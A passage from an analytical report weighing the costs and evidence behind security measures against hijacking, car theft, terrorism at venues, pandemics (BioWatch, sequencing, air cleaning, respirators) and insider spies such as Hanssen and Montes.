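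Methods that rely on spotting the bomber had mixed results. The FBI and police returned 69 cents in benefits per dollar spent. The authors consider this acceptable because they allow costs of up to three times the benefits when so much is uncertain. Airport checkpoints returned 15 cents. Officers who watched passengers for suspicious behaviour returned 5 cents, and a government audit had found that people detect deception from such cues about as well as by guessing.

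### Secondary barriers in 2026

In 2018, Congress required secondary cockpit barriers on new passenger planes. The FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023) implemented this requirement and estimated the cost at $35,000 per plane. The crew must close the barrier before opening the cockpit door, and the barrier must delay an attacker for at least five seconds so the crew has time to shut the door again.

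The rule was due to take effect in August 2025. According to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Grants Delay for Secondary Flight Deck Barrier Rule*, the airlines asked for a two-year delay because the FAA had not yet certified any manufacturer's barrier, and the FAA gave them one year. Southwest began fitting barriers despite the delay and was the first major airline to do so under the mandate, according to the main American pilots' union (ALPA, 2025). The delay ended on 25 August 2026, and Runway Girl Network reports that new planes for American passenger airlines now need a barrier, with very limited exemptions. Airways reports that the FAA refused to exempt two models of small Embraer jet.

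Airlines don't have to add barriers to the roughly 5,900 planes already in service. The FAA's *Secondary Flightdeck Barrier on Commercial Passenger Aircraft Aviation Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2025) estimates that equipping the whole fleet by replacing old planes with new ones could take 25 to 28 years. The advisory committee that considered adding barriers to existing planes couldn't agree on every recommendation. Some members wanted to exempt planes that make short flights and give airlines at least eight years to fit the rest.

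The committee estimated that fitting a barrier to an older plane would cost $87,500. Fitting the whole fleet would cost about $35 million a year, spread over twenty years at 3% interest. If Stewart and Mueller's other figures are kept, barriers would then be worth their cost if hijackers would succeed without them more than once in about 70 years, rather than more than once in 200.

The committee also assumed a much smaller loss than $50 billion. It then counted only 20% of the loss from a hijacked regional jet, because it assumed that pilots open the door on every long flight but on only 20% of regional flights. This reduction would make sense if hijackers chose flights at random, but a hijacker can choose a longer flight or wait for the door to open. The committee's claim that small planes would do less damage is a better argument for exempting them.

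ALPA wants barriers on every plane, so that protection doesn't depend on which plane a flight uses. While only some planes have barriers, a hijacker can look for one that doesn't.

In November 2026, a passenger allegedly tried to storm the cockpit of a United Airlines flight from Newark to New Orleans while claiming to have a bomb. The plane landed safely. Hurley's *Passenger arrested after attempted cockpit breach, bomb threat on flight from Newark* reports that officials had not said whether he got through the cockpit door or how the crew and passengers responded, so it is not yet clear whether the door stopped him.

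### When the attacker is already inside

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. His co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the plane to descend. Crew members can open the cockpit door with an emergency code, but the person inside can block it, so that a hijacker can't get in by forcing the code out of a flight attendant. The captain pounded on the door until the plane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

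A similar crash had already happened in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked his co-pilot out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the ground in Namibia, killing 33 people.

If hardened doors save 50 lives a year in the United States alone, the 183 deaths worldwide are small compared with the benefit. But the estimate of 50 depends on an assumption about how often hijackers would repeat 11 September, while the 183 deaths actually happened. Some of those people might have died even without the stronger doors. According to American investigators, the captain of EgyptAir flight 990 got back into the cockpit in 1999 but couldn't stop his co-pilot from flying the plane into the Atlantic. Egypt disputes their account.

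The obvious remedy is to keep two people in the cockpit, so that one can open the door. US airlines already did this by sending in a flight attendant whenever a pilot left. Europe's regulator recommended the same within days of the Germanwings crash, but in 2016 it let airlines decide.

### Guards whom nobody can predict

A guard who can't be everywhere can still be hard to avoid. Suppose he can protect one of two airport terminals each day. An attack would do $30 million of damage at the large terminal or $10 million at the small one, but none at the terminal he is guarding. The attacker can watch the airport for weeks before choosing a target.

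If the guard is at the large terminal with probability x, an attack there does an average of 30(1 − x) million dollars of damage, and an attack on the small terminal does an average of 10x million. The attacker will choose the terminal where the average damage is higher. The guard does best when the two averages are equal, at x = 75%.

| Guard's plan | Attacker's best target | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
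| Alternate between terminals each day | Large, on a day when the guard is away | $30 million |
| Toss a coin each day | Large | $15 million |
| Always guard the large terminal | Small | $10 million |
| Choose the large terminal at random, 75% of the time | Either | $7.5 million |

The plan passes Kerckhoffs's test because the attacker gains nothing by knowing about the 75%. But it reduces average damage by only a quarter compared with always guarding the large terminal. Randomness helps more when the targets are alike. If an attack on either terminal would do $20 million of damage, choosing at random which one to guard cuts the average damage to $10 million, from $20 million with a fixed guard.

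Randomizing the guard's location can also deter attacks. Suppose getting caught would be as bad for the attacker as $20 million of damage would be good. The guard should then be at the large terminal 62.5% of the time. An attack on either terminal would leave the attacker worse off by the equivalent of $1.25 million on average, so he would do better not to attack. A suicide bomber who doesn't mind getting caught would still attack.

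Los Angeles airport police began using this idea in 2007, with a program called ARMOR that Milind Tambe's group developed at the University of Southern California. The program schedules checkpoints on the roads into the airport and assigns dog teams to terminals. Its schedules favour the more valuable targets but remain unpredictable. In its designers' simulations, ARMOR did better than patrols that ignored the value of the targets.

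Police have found guns at the checkpoints. But the airport ran no controlled experiment, so it is unclear how many of those guns they would have found with an ordinary timetable, and attacks are too rare to show whether ARMOR prevents any. A related program later helped to schedule air marshals, but however well they are scheduled, most flights have no marshal on board.

### Hidden car trackers

Car theft is common enough to study with statistics. In 1998 the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt published a study of LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police can switch the transmitter on and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one.

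LoJack, a hidden car tracker, went on sale in American cities in different years, partly because state authorities had to approve it first. Ayres and Levitt used these differences to compare theft rates in large cities from 1981 to 1994. They estimated that every three trackers in a central city prevented about one theft a year, even though only around 2% of cars had one. They found no matching rise in other crimes. Owners of the trackers received less than a tenth of the benefit, because thieves who couldn't tell which cars had trackers also stole fewer of the unprotected ones.

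Trackers could matter even when few cars have them, because thieves steal repeatedly. If 2% of cars have a tracker, a thief who steals 50 cars a year has a 64% chance of taking at least one that leads the police to him, and perhaps to the workshop where his partners strip the cars. If hidden protection were equally rare among terrorist targets, a terrorist who plans a single attack would have only a 2% chance of encountering it. Hidden protection should therefore deter people who attack repeatedly much more than people who attack once.

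A later study found displacement when thieves could tell which cars were protected. In Mexico, Ford put LoJack into all new cars of certain models, but only in some states, and publicised this. The economist Marco Gonzalez-Navarro reported in 2013 that thefts of those cars fell by about half, while thefts of the same models rose in neighbouring states where they had no tracker. The Mexican thieves knew which cars to avoid, so this doesn't contradict Ayres and Levitt, but it suggests that a government shouldn't expect the American results from visible protection.

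### Where attackers go instead

Terrorists also change targets. American airports began screening every passenger with metal detectors in January 1973. In a 1993 paper on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell sharply after screening began, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Likewise, after the United States strengthened its embassies in 1976, attacks on them fell, but terrorists assassinated more people elsewhere.

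Studies of this kind can't track individual terrorists from one target to another, and other things changed in the 1970s too. But both shifts are what one would expect if terrorists look for the easiest way to attack. Stewart and Mueller agree that a terrorist facing today's airport security would be sensible to give up on planes and attack something else, because other targets are almost unlimited.

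Displacement seldom cancels the whole benefit. If cockpit doors prevent 50 deaths a year from hijackings, but the deterred hijackers kill 10 people a year in other ways, the doors still save 40 lives a year, at a cost of $1 million each. In ordinary crime, displacement often doesn't happen at all. In 2009, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement in about a quarter of the comparisons, and a drop in nearby crime in about as many.

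Attackers may try to bypass a security measure instead of changing targets. In 2016, an airport worker in Somalia handed a passenger a laptop containing a bomb after the passenger had gone through the checkpoint. The bomb went off, but the plane survived. In Stewart and Mueller's model, this kind of insider help raises a bomber's chance of success on an American plane from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 9. The chance doesn't rise further because several layers of protection, including the strength of the plane, don't depend on the checkpoint.

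### Preparing every venue

Since terrorists can choose among so many targets, a government may want to protect all of them a little. Britain's Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 tries to do this. It is also called Martyn's Law, after Martyn Hett, who was one of 22 people killed by a suicide bomber at the Manchester Arena in 2017. Hett's mother, Figen Murray, campaigned for it.

The UK's Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 applies to places such as theatres, shops and places of worship, whether or not anyone has threatened them. Venues that expect 200 or more people at a time must plan how to evacuate visitors, move them to safety inside, lock the doors and tell them what is happening. Venues that expect 800 or more must also take reasonable steps to make an attack less likely or less harmful, such as monitoring the site and controlling who comes in. Parliament passed the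 Act in April 2025, and the government promised venues at least two years to prepare.

Critics said the cost would fall on village halls and other small venues that terrorists are very unlikely to attack. The government responded by raising the lower threshold from 100 people to 200. In 2023 its own regulatory watchdog had rated the cost-benefit case for an earlier draft "not fit for purpose".

The government later estimated that the Act would cost a smaller venue about £330 a year and a larger one about £5,000. With around 155,000 smaller venues and 24,000 larger ones, the total is roughly £180 million a year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the Act would have to prevent about 90 deaths a year for the value of the lives saved alone to cover its cost. Terrorists killed about 100 people in Great Britain over the twenty years from 2005.

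The Act therefore can't pass the break-even rule if the only benefit counted is preventing deaths from attacks like those of recent decades. Preventing injuries and economic damage would add to the benefits, as would better responses to other emergencies, since staff who know how to clear a building will do it better in a fire. Attacks could also become more frequent or deadlier, and the Act could then prevent more harm. The case is stronger for cheap procedures than for expensive equipment that is useful only in a terrorist attack.

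The Manchester bombing also suggests that preparation can save few lives once a bomb has gone off. The public inquiry concluded that, with better emergency care, one of the 22 victims would probably have survived and another would have had only a remote chance. A plan to lock the doors could save more people in a gun or knife attack, because such an attack lasts longer.

### Twenty-four years without an attempt

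The FAA committee needed to estimate how often terrorists would try to seize an American plane, but there had been no attempts since 2001. It used an engineering formula for events that have never happened, which divides 0.693 by the length of the record. The result is the rate at which there would have been an even chance of seeing no events in that time. The committee measured the record in flight hours, and either its hours or its answer is wrong by a factor of ten. For 24 years without an attempt, the formula gives a rate of one attempt in about 35 years. The rule of three gives a more cautious upper limit of one in 8 years.

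Even that limit is far below the 2.4 attacks a year needed to justify the air marshals. For deterrence to make up the difference, the marshals would have to have deterred dozens of attacks while flying on a small fraction of planes, alongside all the other security.

The same record provides almost no evidence on whether secondary barriers are worth their cost. On new planes, they are if hijackers would otherwise succeed more than once in 200 years. At that rate, there would be an 89% chance of 24 years without an attack. If attacks came only once in 1,000 years, so that the barriers were a waste of money, the chance would be 98%. It would take about 600 years without an attack to show that the rate was below one in 200 years. As with the FBI's work, the absence of attacks may also be partly due to the security itself.

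Because terrorist attacks are rare, it is much easier to show that an expensive measure is wasteful than to show that a cheap one works. Air marshals cost more than they are worth under almost any reasonable assumptions. Reinforced cockpit doors are worth the money if hijackers would otherwise succeed even once a century, and nobody has the evidence to rule that out. When a government can't tell which plane or building a terrorist will choose, it should buy cheap protection for all the likely targets before buying expensive protection for a few.

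## Evidence from biosecurity

Researchers can test some protections against a future pandemic on the respiratory infections, such as flu, that people catch every winter. For example, they can clean the air in some nursing homes and not others, then compare how many people fall ill. Hijackings are too rare to test cockpit doors this way. Biosecurity also offers evidence from a detector that the American government has run for more than twenty years.

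### Stealth and wildfire pandemics

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of pandemic that could make a society collapse. In a "wildfire" pandemic, a disease spreads fast and kills many of the people who catch it, so everyone soon knows about it. In a "stealth" pandemic, a virus spreads around the world with mild symptoms or none, and people become seriously ill years later, as with untreated HIV.

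A wildfire pandemic would be obvious without a detector, but vaccines would probably come too late. The Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of North Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery, and the American government aims to make vaccines widely available within 130 days. Gopal and colleagues fear that the workers who provide food, water, power and policing would die or refuse to work, and that people sheltering at home would then have to go out. During the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which killed about 10% of patients, some families tried to stop nurses from going to work, though most nurses went. The main defence against a wildfire pandemic is therefore protective equipment that workers trust.

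That equipment would be little use in a stealth pandemic, because it would stay in storage until somebody raised the alarm. Even then, politicians might not order costly measures if no one had died or was in hospital. Clean air in public buildings would protect people whether or not anyone had noticed the virus or believed in it.

Gopal and colleagues know of no natural disease that fits the stealth description and at most one, smallpox, that fits the wildfire description. They expect accidents and deliberate misuse to be the main dangers. Some of these researchers work on the sequencing and equipment they recommend, so the evidence for each measure is worth checking separately.

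### BioWatch

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American government set up BioWatch, a network of air samplers in large cities. Every day, workers take the samplers' filters to a laboratory, which tests them for the genes of a few dangerous germs. According to GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), a review by Congress's auditors, there were about 600 samplers and the programme cost nearly $87 million in 2015. The laboratory gets a result 12 to 36 hours after a sampler catches a germ.

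BioWatch raised 149 alarms from 2003 to 2014, and none was caused by an attack. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that health officials disregarded the alarms, sometimes after hours of tense discussion. Most came from harmless relatives of the bacterium that causes rabbit fever. Homeland Security officials objected to the term "false positives" because the samplers had detected something real. But every alarm was false for the purpose of deciding whether to hand out antibiotics, because officials making that decision need to know whether there has been an attack.

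BioWatch's test rarely gives a false alarm. With 600 samplers, the laboratories check about 219,000 filters a year, so 12 false alarms a year is about one for every 18,000 filters. But because attacks are so rare, almost all alarms would still be false. If terrorists attacked once every twenty years and BioWatch detected every attack, only about 1 alarm in 250 would be real.

Nobody knows how likely BioWatch is to detect an attack. Officials told GAO that the system could detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never set the performance standards needed to check this. Scientists couldn't release deadly germs over a city, so they tested the system with harmless substitutes and in sealed chambers.

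Whether BioWatch is worth its cost depends on what share of attacks it would detect, which is unknown. Suppose an early warning in a large attack would save 2,000 lives, worth $20 billion at $10 million each. If BioWatch detects half of such attacks, it pays for itself if one would occur at least every 115 years. If it detects 5%, one would have to occur at least every 11 or 12 years.

*Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that the programme had samplers in only 22 states and tested for only 6 of 14 known threats. Workers had missed some daily samples in 34 of the 35 areas with samplers, but the auditors counted only about 900 missed samples over 21 months, or roughly one in 400 if there were still 600 samplers. The programme had also stopped organising full-scale exercises,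 which was probably more serious because a warning saves lives only if officials act on it quickly.

The department has struggled to replace BioWatch. It cancelled an automated version in 2014, then tried sensors designed to detect unusual particles in the air. HSToday reports that these sensors couldn't distinguish pollen or dust from dangerous germs and detected simulated viruses in only 8 of 168 test attempts. GAO's *Biodefense* also lists soil and diesel exhaust as possible causes of false alarms. The department paused the project, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

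The old system, BioWatch, is still running. FEMA's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) offered $35 million for field operations in more than 30 metropolitan areas, home to about a third of Americans. Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026) reports that BioWatch's parent office has closed and its staff have moved elsewhere in the Department of Homeland Security. According to AFCEA, the 2027 budget proposal would keep funding BioWatch and place the office inside the government's cybersecurity agency. The department also plans "large investments" in detecting biological threats, according to Wilkinson's *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026).

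BioWatch may survive partly because of fear of blame. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, writes that no one wanted to shut down a flawed project that might one day catch a real attack. BioWatch also helped Seattle respond to COVID-19, according to an opinion piece in The Hill, because its committees were the only place where health and public-safety leaders there met regularly. But a city could hold those meetings without any samplers.

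### Sequencing sewage and swabs

BioWatch can find only the germs on its list. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of genetic material from everything in a sample. Esvelt (2022) argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* that this could reliably detect any biological threat that spreads exponentially. Analysts would look for fragments that keep becoming more common in sewage from aircraft and airports. A virus must spread to cause a pandemic, so this kind of test could detect even a new one. Standard sequencing would probably miss mirror bacteria, however.

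How many people a new virus infects before it shows up in sewage depends on the virus. In a 2025 modelling study, Simon Grimm and colleagues compared sewage data with infection rates and found large differences. Influenza, for example, was much harder to detect than COVID-19.

Suppose that when 1% of a city's residents have caught a virus in the past week, one in 10 million genetic fragments in the sewage comes from it. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments a week will then find about 100 from the virus. If analysts need 100 to be confident, they will notice the virus at that point. Reading ten times as many fragments would let them notice it when only 0.1% of residents had caught it in the past week. If infections double every three days, that gives about ten days' more warning.

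A ten-day delay in warning matters a great deal in a wildfire pandemic, but in a stealth pandemic even the later warning would come while nearly everyone was uninfected and years before most victims became ill.

Nasal swabs from travellers can contain much more of a virus than sewage does, but only if at least one of the travellers swabbed is infected. When 1 traveller in 1,000 carries the virus, 1,000 swabs have a 63% chance of including one from a carrier. It takes about 3,000 swabs to raise that chance to 95%.

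Ordinary cold viruses also spread exponentially every winter, so someone has to decide which of the genetic fragments becoming more common come from a dangerous virus. Gopal and colleagues suggest recruiting respected scientists and doctors in advance to make that judgement within days and persuade the public to act on it. A virus with obvious signs of engineering would be easier to judge than one that looked natural.

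### Ventilation and filters

Ventilation replaces the air in a room, and filters remove particles from it. If a room's air mixes well, the average concentration of germs is inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces it, so going from two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration by about two-thirds. This does little to protect someone from a cough at close range.

It is much easier to show that a machine removes germs than to show that it prevents illness. In 2021 Andrew Conway Morris and colleagues put portable air cleaners in a COVID-19 ward in Cambridge, England. They found the virus in the air on all five days they tested before turning on the machines, none of the five days with the machines running, and four of the five days after turning them off. The study didn't measure whether fewer people caught COVID-19.

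The two can differ partly because a person in a heavily contaminated room may still inhale enough germs to become infected after a filter has removed most of them. In a common model, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the average number of infectious doses a person inhales, so one dose gives a 63% chance. The table compares a nurse who would inhale 20 doses during a shift with a visitor who would inhale 0.2.

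| Share of germs removed | Nurse's chance of infection | Visitor's chance of infection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 99.9% | 18% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 86% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

Halving the germs almost halves the visitor's risk but does nothing useful for the nurse.

In the Italian region of Marche, researchers compared COVID-19 cases in more than 10,000 classrooms. The risk was about 80% lower in classrooms with the strongest mechanical ventilation than in classrooms that relied on opening windows. But ventilation was not assigned at random, so schools with good ventilation may have differed in other ways.

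A randomised trial in three Australian nursing homes, published in 2024, is better evidence, though it was too small to settle whether filters work. The 135 residents had air purifiers in their rooms for about six months, with a high-grade filter for half of that time and no filter for the other half, so each resident served as their own comparison. In the main result, the odds of a respiratory infection were 43% lower with the filter, but the uncertainty ranged from 68% lower to 4% higher, so the difference could have been due to chance. Among the 104 residents who finished the trial, 24% had an infection with the filter and 36% without it, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

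### Germicidal ultraviolet light

Ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria. Traditional lamps can harm skin and eyes, so engineers point them at the air near the ceiling, where air currents carry germs into the light. Newer far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates human skin or eyes, so they can shine on occupied parts of a room.

Gopal and colleagues report that far-UVC light within North American workplace exposure limits can inactivate 90% of airborne viruses in a minute. They call this about nine times as effective as an aircraft's ventilation, which replaces the air every three minutes. If the air is well mixed, however, it is about seven times as effective. In a room-sized test chamber at the University of Leeds, far-UVC lamps cut the level of airborne bacteria by about 98%.

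In a hospital in Lima, Rod Escombe and colleagues piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. About 35% of the animals that breathed untreated air were infected, compared with 9.5% of those that breathed air from the ward when ultraviolet lamps near its ceiling were on. This is indirect evidence about people, who can also be infected outside the ward, whereas the animals breathed only ward air.

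Trials of ultraviolet lamps in schools have had mixed results. During a measles epidemic in 1941, William Wells and colleagues found that 13% of susceptible children caught measles in classrooms with lamps, compared with 54% in classrooms without them. When other researchers tried lamps in rural schools in New York State, measles spread anyway, probably because the children shared buses. A British trial in the 1950s also found little overall benefit.

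The most relevant modern trial was also disappointing. In four South Australian nursing homes, researchers put ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of some zones, then swapped which zones had them. They recorded 596 respiratory infections over about two years. The infection rate was 9% lower with the lamps, but the data were consistent with anything from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase. A second analysis of the same data found 12% fewer infections a week. The lamps didn't cover bedrooms, where residents spend much of their time and receive care.

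A 10% reduction from ultraviolet light would still be valuable in ordinary winters, because Gopal and colleagues report that infectious disease costs American employers about $300 billion a year in lost productivity. Preventing even 5% of that loss would be worth up to $15 billion a year without any pandemic. But we shouldn't expect a lamp that removes 98% of germs to prevent anything close to 98% of infections.

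### Respirators

A respirator filters its wearer's air wherever they go. In theory, a disposable N95 mask blocks 95% of small particles. Gopal and colleagues cite tests in which it blocked 79–90% of coronavirus particles when worn correctly and 57–86% when worn loosely.

Elastomeric respirators have a soft, rubber-like facepiece and replaceable filters, so a worker can reuse one for months. Supporters estimate that most of them cut the particles a wearer inhales at least a hundredfold. Gopal and colleagues think most users wouldn't get even a tenfold reduction, because the seal depends on individual fitting, which isn't feasible for millions of workers in an emergency. In the nurse's case, the chance of infection would be 18% with a hundredfold reduction and 86% with a tenfold reduction.

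If the infected person wears one too, the reductions multiply. Two reductions of a hundredfold each let through one particle in 10,000, while two of tenfold each let through one in 100. Gopal and colleagues would rather give essential workers powered respirators, which blow clean air around the face and don't need a tight seal. They admit current models are expensive, noisy and often uncomfortable.

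In an American trial published in 2019, Lewis Radonovich and colleagues randomly assigned 2,862 health workers to wear N95s or ordinary medical masks near patients. Each season, 8.2% of workers in the N95 group caught flu, compared with 7.2% in the medical mask group, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups could still catch flu at home or in the canteen. The trial had no unmasked group, so it couldn't show how much either kind of mask helped.

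A trial with more than 340,000 adults in 600 Bangladeshi villages tested handing out free masks and encouraging people to wear them. The share of people wearing a mask properly rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed cases of COVID-19 with symptoms fell by about 9%. Most people still didn't wear a mask properly, so wider use would probably have prevented more cases. Neither trial tested reusable respirators, and most of the evidence for those comes from measuring how well they fit.

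### Stockpiles for essential workers

A respirator helps only if a worker has it when the pandemic starts. Estimates of how many Americans would have to keep working outside their homes range from 12 million to 45 million. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, or $200 million a year if they last ten years in storage.

Nobody can run a trial of a respirator stockpile against a wildfire pandemic, but the break-even rule still applies. If the stockpile would save one million lives, worth $10 million each, it pays for itself when the chance of such a pandemic is above 0.002% a year, or once in 50,000 years. Gopal and colleagues put the chance of a natural one at between zero and 0.1% a year. At 0.1%, the stockpile would be worth its cost even if it saved only 20,000 lives. If the chance is zero, only the risk of accidents and attacks could justify the stockpile.

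Stockpiles are easy to cut in years without a pandemic. In 2006 California began buying 50 million N95 masks, along with ventilators and mobile hospitals. It stopped paying to maintain them in 2011 to save about $6 million a year, and hospitals ran short of masks in 2020. To distribute a stockpile, a government would also have to know who the essential workers are and how to reach them, so Gopal and colleagues want it to keep a list of them and sign delivery contracts in advance.

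### How far transmission has to fall

A measure can end an epidemic without preventing every infection. If each case infects three others, the number of cases shrinks once transmission falls by more than two-thirds, because each case then infects fewer than one other person. In general, transmission must fall by more than 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case would otherwise infect.

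Several weak measures can together make an outbreak shrink. If each case would otherwise infect three people, filters that cut transmission by 40% and masks that cut what remains by 50% would lower that number to 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9, a 70% reduction. An outbreak of 1,000 cases would then fall to about 350 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Without the measures, each of the original 1,000 cases would lead to about 59,000 in that round, if enough people were left to infect.

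| People infected by each case | Reduction needed | People infected after a 70% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9 |
| 5.5 | 82% | 1.65 |

Gopal and colleagues estimate that each Omicron case would infect 4 to 5.5 people in a population with no immunity or precautions. They cite estimates that countries' combined measures against COVID-19, such as distancing and closures, cut transmission by 62–77%. A reduction of that size could stop the spread of a virus if each case would otherwise infect three people, but not if each would infect 5.5.

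The 70% figure also assumes that the two measures work independently and apply everywhere. But the offices with good filters may be the ones where people wear masks, while bars, buses and friends' homes have neither. If half of all infections would normally happen in places with neither, the measures leave 1.5 infections per case untouched and cut the other 1.5 to 0.45. Each case then infects 1.95 people on average, and the epidemic grows. It would grow even with perfect protection in the offices, because each case would still infect 1.5 people elsewhere.

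Incomplete compliance causes the same problem. If half the population always wears a perfect respirator and the other half never does, transmission falls by only half. When each case would otherwise infect three others, more than two-thirds of people would have to wear one for the outbreak to shrink.

### The four pillars

One plan for defending against unforeseen pathogens combines most of these measures in four "pillars": protective equipment; "biohardening" of buildings with filters, ultraviolet light or germ-killing vapours; early detection by sequencing; and medical countermeasures such as vaccines. The first three require no prior knowledge of the pathogen, because any germ has to enter the body and any pandemic has to spread. The plan's supporters think these three could provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

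That price looks too low. It includes less than $500 million for 30 million respirators, or under $17 each. Respirators typically cost $20 to $80, though some manufacturers claim to make them for under $5. The $5–10 million a year for buildings would pay for research on how people could convert a building within two weeks using materials at hand. Installing permanent lamps and filters in every public building would cost far more.

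People may also refuse to cooperate. Supporters reply that anyone facing almost certain death would wear a respirator. That is plausible in a wildfire pandemic, but in a stealth pandemic healthy people would have to wear one for months because of a pattern in sewage samples. Gopal and colleagues report that tight-fitting masks give more than 90% of long-term users headaches or skin problems. Permanent air cleaning requires much less cooperation, but the trials so far give little reason to rely on it alone.

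Critics could also object that the plan gives vaccines too little attention. COVID-19 vaccines saved an estimated 20 million lives in 2021, and they protect people in bars and at home as well as in offices. Supporters answer that nobody can prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen, and that the first three pillars would keep society running while scientists developed a vaccine for a new one.

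The more these measures slow the spread, the more time scientists have to develop a vaccine. Going from 0.1% of people infected to about half takes nine doublings, or 27 days if infections double every three days. If they doubled every six days, scientists would have 54 days. To give scientists the 130 days in the government's vaccine target, the measures would have to keep infections from doubling faster than about every two weeks. Measures too weak to stop a pandemic could still save many lives, but only if governments also keep paying for the research and factories needed to produce the vaccine.

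## Evidence from insider threats

Insiders already have access, and they often know how their employer looks for people like them. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that around 2000, the head of the Cuba unit at FBI headquarters told a colleague, Robert Hanssen, about a secret investigation of a suspected Cuban spy. Hanssen had begun spying for Moscow more than 20 years earlier.

### How long two spies lasted

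Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and sold secrets to Soviet and then Russian intelligence in 1979–81, 1985–91 and 1999–2001. He betrayed dozens of American sources, and Moscow executed at least three of them.

*A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's inspector general, explains how FBI agent Robert Hanssen avoided being caught spying for the KGB. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test or asked for a detailed statement of his finances. He put much of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name, at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. He also searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to see whether anyone suspected him. The system logged these searches, but nobody checked the logs unless there was already an allegation. In 1990 his brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash, and the supervisor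 dismissed the report.

The FBI did look for a spy, but in 1987 a task force reported no evidence of one inside the FBI. The records were too poor to show which employees had known about the two lost sources the task force was studying. That search had little chance of finding Hanssen, so its result was very weak evidence that the FBI had no spy. In the 1990s the FBI became convinced that an innocent CIA officer was the spy. A Russian source exposed Hanssen in late 2000. According to Time's *The FBI Spy*, the evidence included the KGB's original file on him, a recording of his voice and a scrap of rubbish bag with his fingerprints on it. The FBI arrested him in February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

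Hanssen later said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. A convicted spy's word is weak evidence, but Hanssen's behaviour fits his claim. He broke off contact in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew the FBI and CIA were starting a new hunt for spies.

Cuba recruited Ana Montes in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department. The next year she became an analyst at the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. She worked there until the FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, according to the Defense Department inspector general's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005).

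Montes had passed a polygraph test (Intel Today, *Spy Quotes*, 2020). In 1996 a colleague told a security officer about a gut feeling that she was under Cuban influence. The officer interviewed her, she admitted nothing, and he filed the interview away. Four years later he learned that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in Washington, and he passed on his suspicion. *On trail of a superspy on the payroll of Cuba* (Davis, 2007) reports that the FBI took some persuading to open a criminal case.

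The colleague's gut feeling was much too weak to justify firing anyone, but it became useful when a second, independent clue turned up. Keeping it on file had taken almost no effort. An agency that ignored every suspicion it couldn't act on would not have had it when the second clue arrived.

### Workers under false names

North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, using stolen or borrowed identities. Their wages help fund the government, and some of them also steal data. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at 309 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her Arizona home so the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme brought in more than $17 million.

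In August 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that North Koreans had infiltrated more than 320 companies in twelve months, over three times as many as the year before. Some of that rise may be due to companies looking harder for them.

In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains office staff to recognise hackers, hired one of these workers after a background check and four video interviews. The check found nothing because he was using a real American's identity. He began loading malicious software as soon as his work laptop arrived, and the company cut off his access the same day. KnowBe4 said that he had taken no data and that its new employees start with very limited access. The limited access would have reduced the damage even if nobody had noticed the software.

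### Why warnings go nowhere

Many employers hear about such cases and assume that their own staff are different. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) calls this belief "not in my organization" and puts it first in a list of ten common mistakes. Bunn and Sagan wrote for managers of nuclear sites. Because these managers rarely share information about security failures, the guide also uses cases from other fields, including spy agencies, armies, bodyguards and banks.

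This method shows how protection fails but not how often, because the guide doesn't include organisations that made the same mistakes and came to no harm.

One case is the assassination of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her Sikh bodyguards in October 1984. That June, she had sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials then suggested moving her Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her compound, but she refused because it would damage her reputation for treating all religions alike. Her security staff prepared for an attack from outside. Her objection to singling out guards by religion had merit, since nearly all the Sikh guards were presumably loyal. A precaution that applied to every guard would have met her objection.

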